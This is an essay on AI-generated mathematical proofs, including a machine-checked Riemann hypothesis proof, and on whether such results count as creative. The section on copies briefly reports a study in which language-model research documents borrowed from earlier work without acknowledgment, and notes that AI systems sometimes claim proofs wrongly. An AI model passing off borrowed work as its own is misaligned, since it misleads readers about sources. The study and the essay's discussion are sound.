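The proof came as 17 million lines of computer-checkable code. The Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain the proof checker and its library, certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), confirming that each step was valid and that the code proved the right statement. Rubinstein (2026) repeated the check with an independently written program in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. He is also writing a guide for human readers. The draft of 22 November ran to 265 pages and still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it didn't prove. Mathematicians could therefore be sure that the Riemann hypothesis was true before most of them could understand why.

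### Proofs that are hard to follow

*The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) begins with the mathematician William Thurston's remark that the product of mathematics is "clarity and understanding", not theorems by themselves. By that standard, a correct proof is unfinished if nobody can follow it.

Some mathematicians complain that AI proofs are hard to interpret. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) suggests this may be because AI has a distinct style. The researchers had AI models prove propositions from Euclid's *Elements* and compared which earlier results each proof cited. The AI proofs resembled one another nearly twice as much as they resembled human ones.

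That doesn't make the AI proofs less valid or less new, and it is even slight evidence against copying. But people rely heavily on reusable lemmas to carry an idea from one problem to the next, and so far they have had to extract many of these lemmas from the proofs afterwards. That may change, since an AI that can find a proof can also tidy one. Rubinstein reports a shortened version of the Riemann proof dated 25 November, five days after the first version.

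### Copies and old books

In 2025 Tarun Gupta and Danish Pruthi asked 13 experts to search for the sources of 50 research documents written by language models. The experts concluded that 24 per cent of the documents paraphrased or borrowed heavily from earlier work without acknowledging it. Reviewers who only rate how novel an idea seems, like those Si and colleagues recruited, can easily miss such borrowing.

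The mathematical results raise a milder form of the same worry. Wood points out that the AI's paper on unit distances left out closely related earlier work. Mathematicians would assume that a human author who left it out hadn't known about it and had thought of the ideas independently, but they can't assume this of a model trained on most of the literature. Xie likewise lists "rediscovery without citation" as a recurring pattern.

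Copying can explain where parts of these proofs came from, but the model had no disproof of Erdős's conjecture to copy. The forum essay *why i no longer find rationalist ai safety arguments* uses Deutsch's ideas to argue that language models only "remix what exists in their training corpus". That claim is false if it means the corpus already contained the results. It could mean only that the corpus contained their parts, but that is also true of most human proofs.

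A cleaner test would control what the system is trained on. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested training a model only on texts from before general relativity and seeing whether it produces the theory. This would be hard to do because there is much less old text to train on, and that text can include notes and prefaces added later. An experimenter who asks the model to reconcile gravity with special relativity has also given it the problem Einstein was trying to solve. And a model that produced a hundred theories, including Nordström's and Einstein's, would still have to determine which was better.

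*Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes something like a small version of this test. Its developers gave the unit distance problem to a team of AI agents without internet access. The system carried forward partial results, objections and failed attempts over 15 rounds and arrived at the main structure of OpenAI's construction. If the underlying model's training text ended before OpenAI's announcement, this was a real rediscovery, but the developers chose the problem knowing that a counterexample existed.

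### How the four accounts fare

If new ideas come from combining old ones, a system that knows the technical literature of every field should find links that specialists miss. The unit distance result fits this closely, and Xie found many established methods used in new settings. But the parts of the unit distance result had been available for decades, and Sawin's calculation shows that the obvious way of combining them gives no improvement. "New" devices may have classical parts, so the strange code in the Unique Games proof may not be the better evidence against the account that it appears to be. On that definition of "new", no discovery could count against recombination, which is the triviality objection again.

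The theory of variation and selection predicts that AI will succeed first where there is an easy, reliable test, and so far that looks right. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky expects the methods to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test". The theory also predicts many failures. Daniel Litt notes that the best autonomous AI mathematics has come from going through lists of problems and solving some of them, and Wood warns that a published success doesn't show how often AI has claimed a proof and been wrong. The evidence is worse for the theory's claim that variation is blind, because nobody could have found the Jacobian counterexample by blind trial. Campbell's defenders would answer that the search was guided by the training text, which records what worked for earlier mathematicians.

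The Riemann proof poses a problem for Boden's account. Rubinstein found that the proof depends only on the proof checker's three standard axioms, so if the conceptual space is mathematics, the solution to its most famous problem was pure exploration. One could choose a narrower space, such as the codes used in earlier hardness proofs, and call the new code a transformation. That seems fair, but then the depth of the achievement depends on where one draws the boundary. Wiggins's version works better because it separates the rules of a space from the way people search it. The belief that Erdős was right had never been a rule of geometry, but it affected how people searched.

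Popper's cycle of guesses and criticism describes the records of AI reasoning well. The unit distance model tried ideas and dropped them, and *Stellar Colosseum* stores objections for use in the next round. The past year's results weaken Deutsch's stronger claim, that present language models can't create explanations, but don't refute it. The new proofs contain ideas that impressed experts, and Shankar credits the models with "original ingenious ideas". An argument that shows why Erdős's bound fails explains something, at least within mathematics. Deutsch can still reply that people supplied the problems.

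### Finding a problem and explaining the world

Humans gave the AI systems both the problems and the history of work on them, as Frank (2026) stresses in *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?*. A colleague told the mathematician Olle Häggström that AI can't be truly creative, because no AI has come up with a question on a par with the Riemann hypothesis. Häggström (2026), in *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, replies that people are frantically changing the standard for creativity.

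Häggström has a point, since hardly any mathematician has asked a question that good. But posing a problem is a different achievement from solving one, and the colleague would have been right to separate them in 2020 too. The two still overlap, because these systems find new problems while solving the one they have. To disprove Erdős's conjecture, the model had to replace a question about points with one about number systems, and Claude's suggestion about √X answered a question that nobody had asked before that project. The 2026 results don't show a system deciding that a different problem is more interesting and working on that instead. Gowers guesses that AI will soon be good at asking interesting questions and building theories as well.

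A proof checker can't show whether an explanation of something in the world, such as a theory of gravity, is true. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that in November AI systems helped to produce a candidate framework for quantizing gravity, and that human researchers still set the agenda. Even if the mathematics of such a framework is flawless, physicists have to find out whether it describes what gravity does and where its predictions differ from those of its rivals. Quantum effects of gravity are so weak that testing the framework could take much longer than writing it down.
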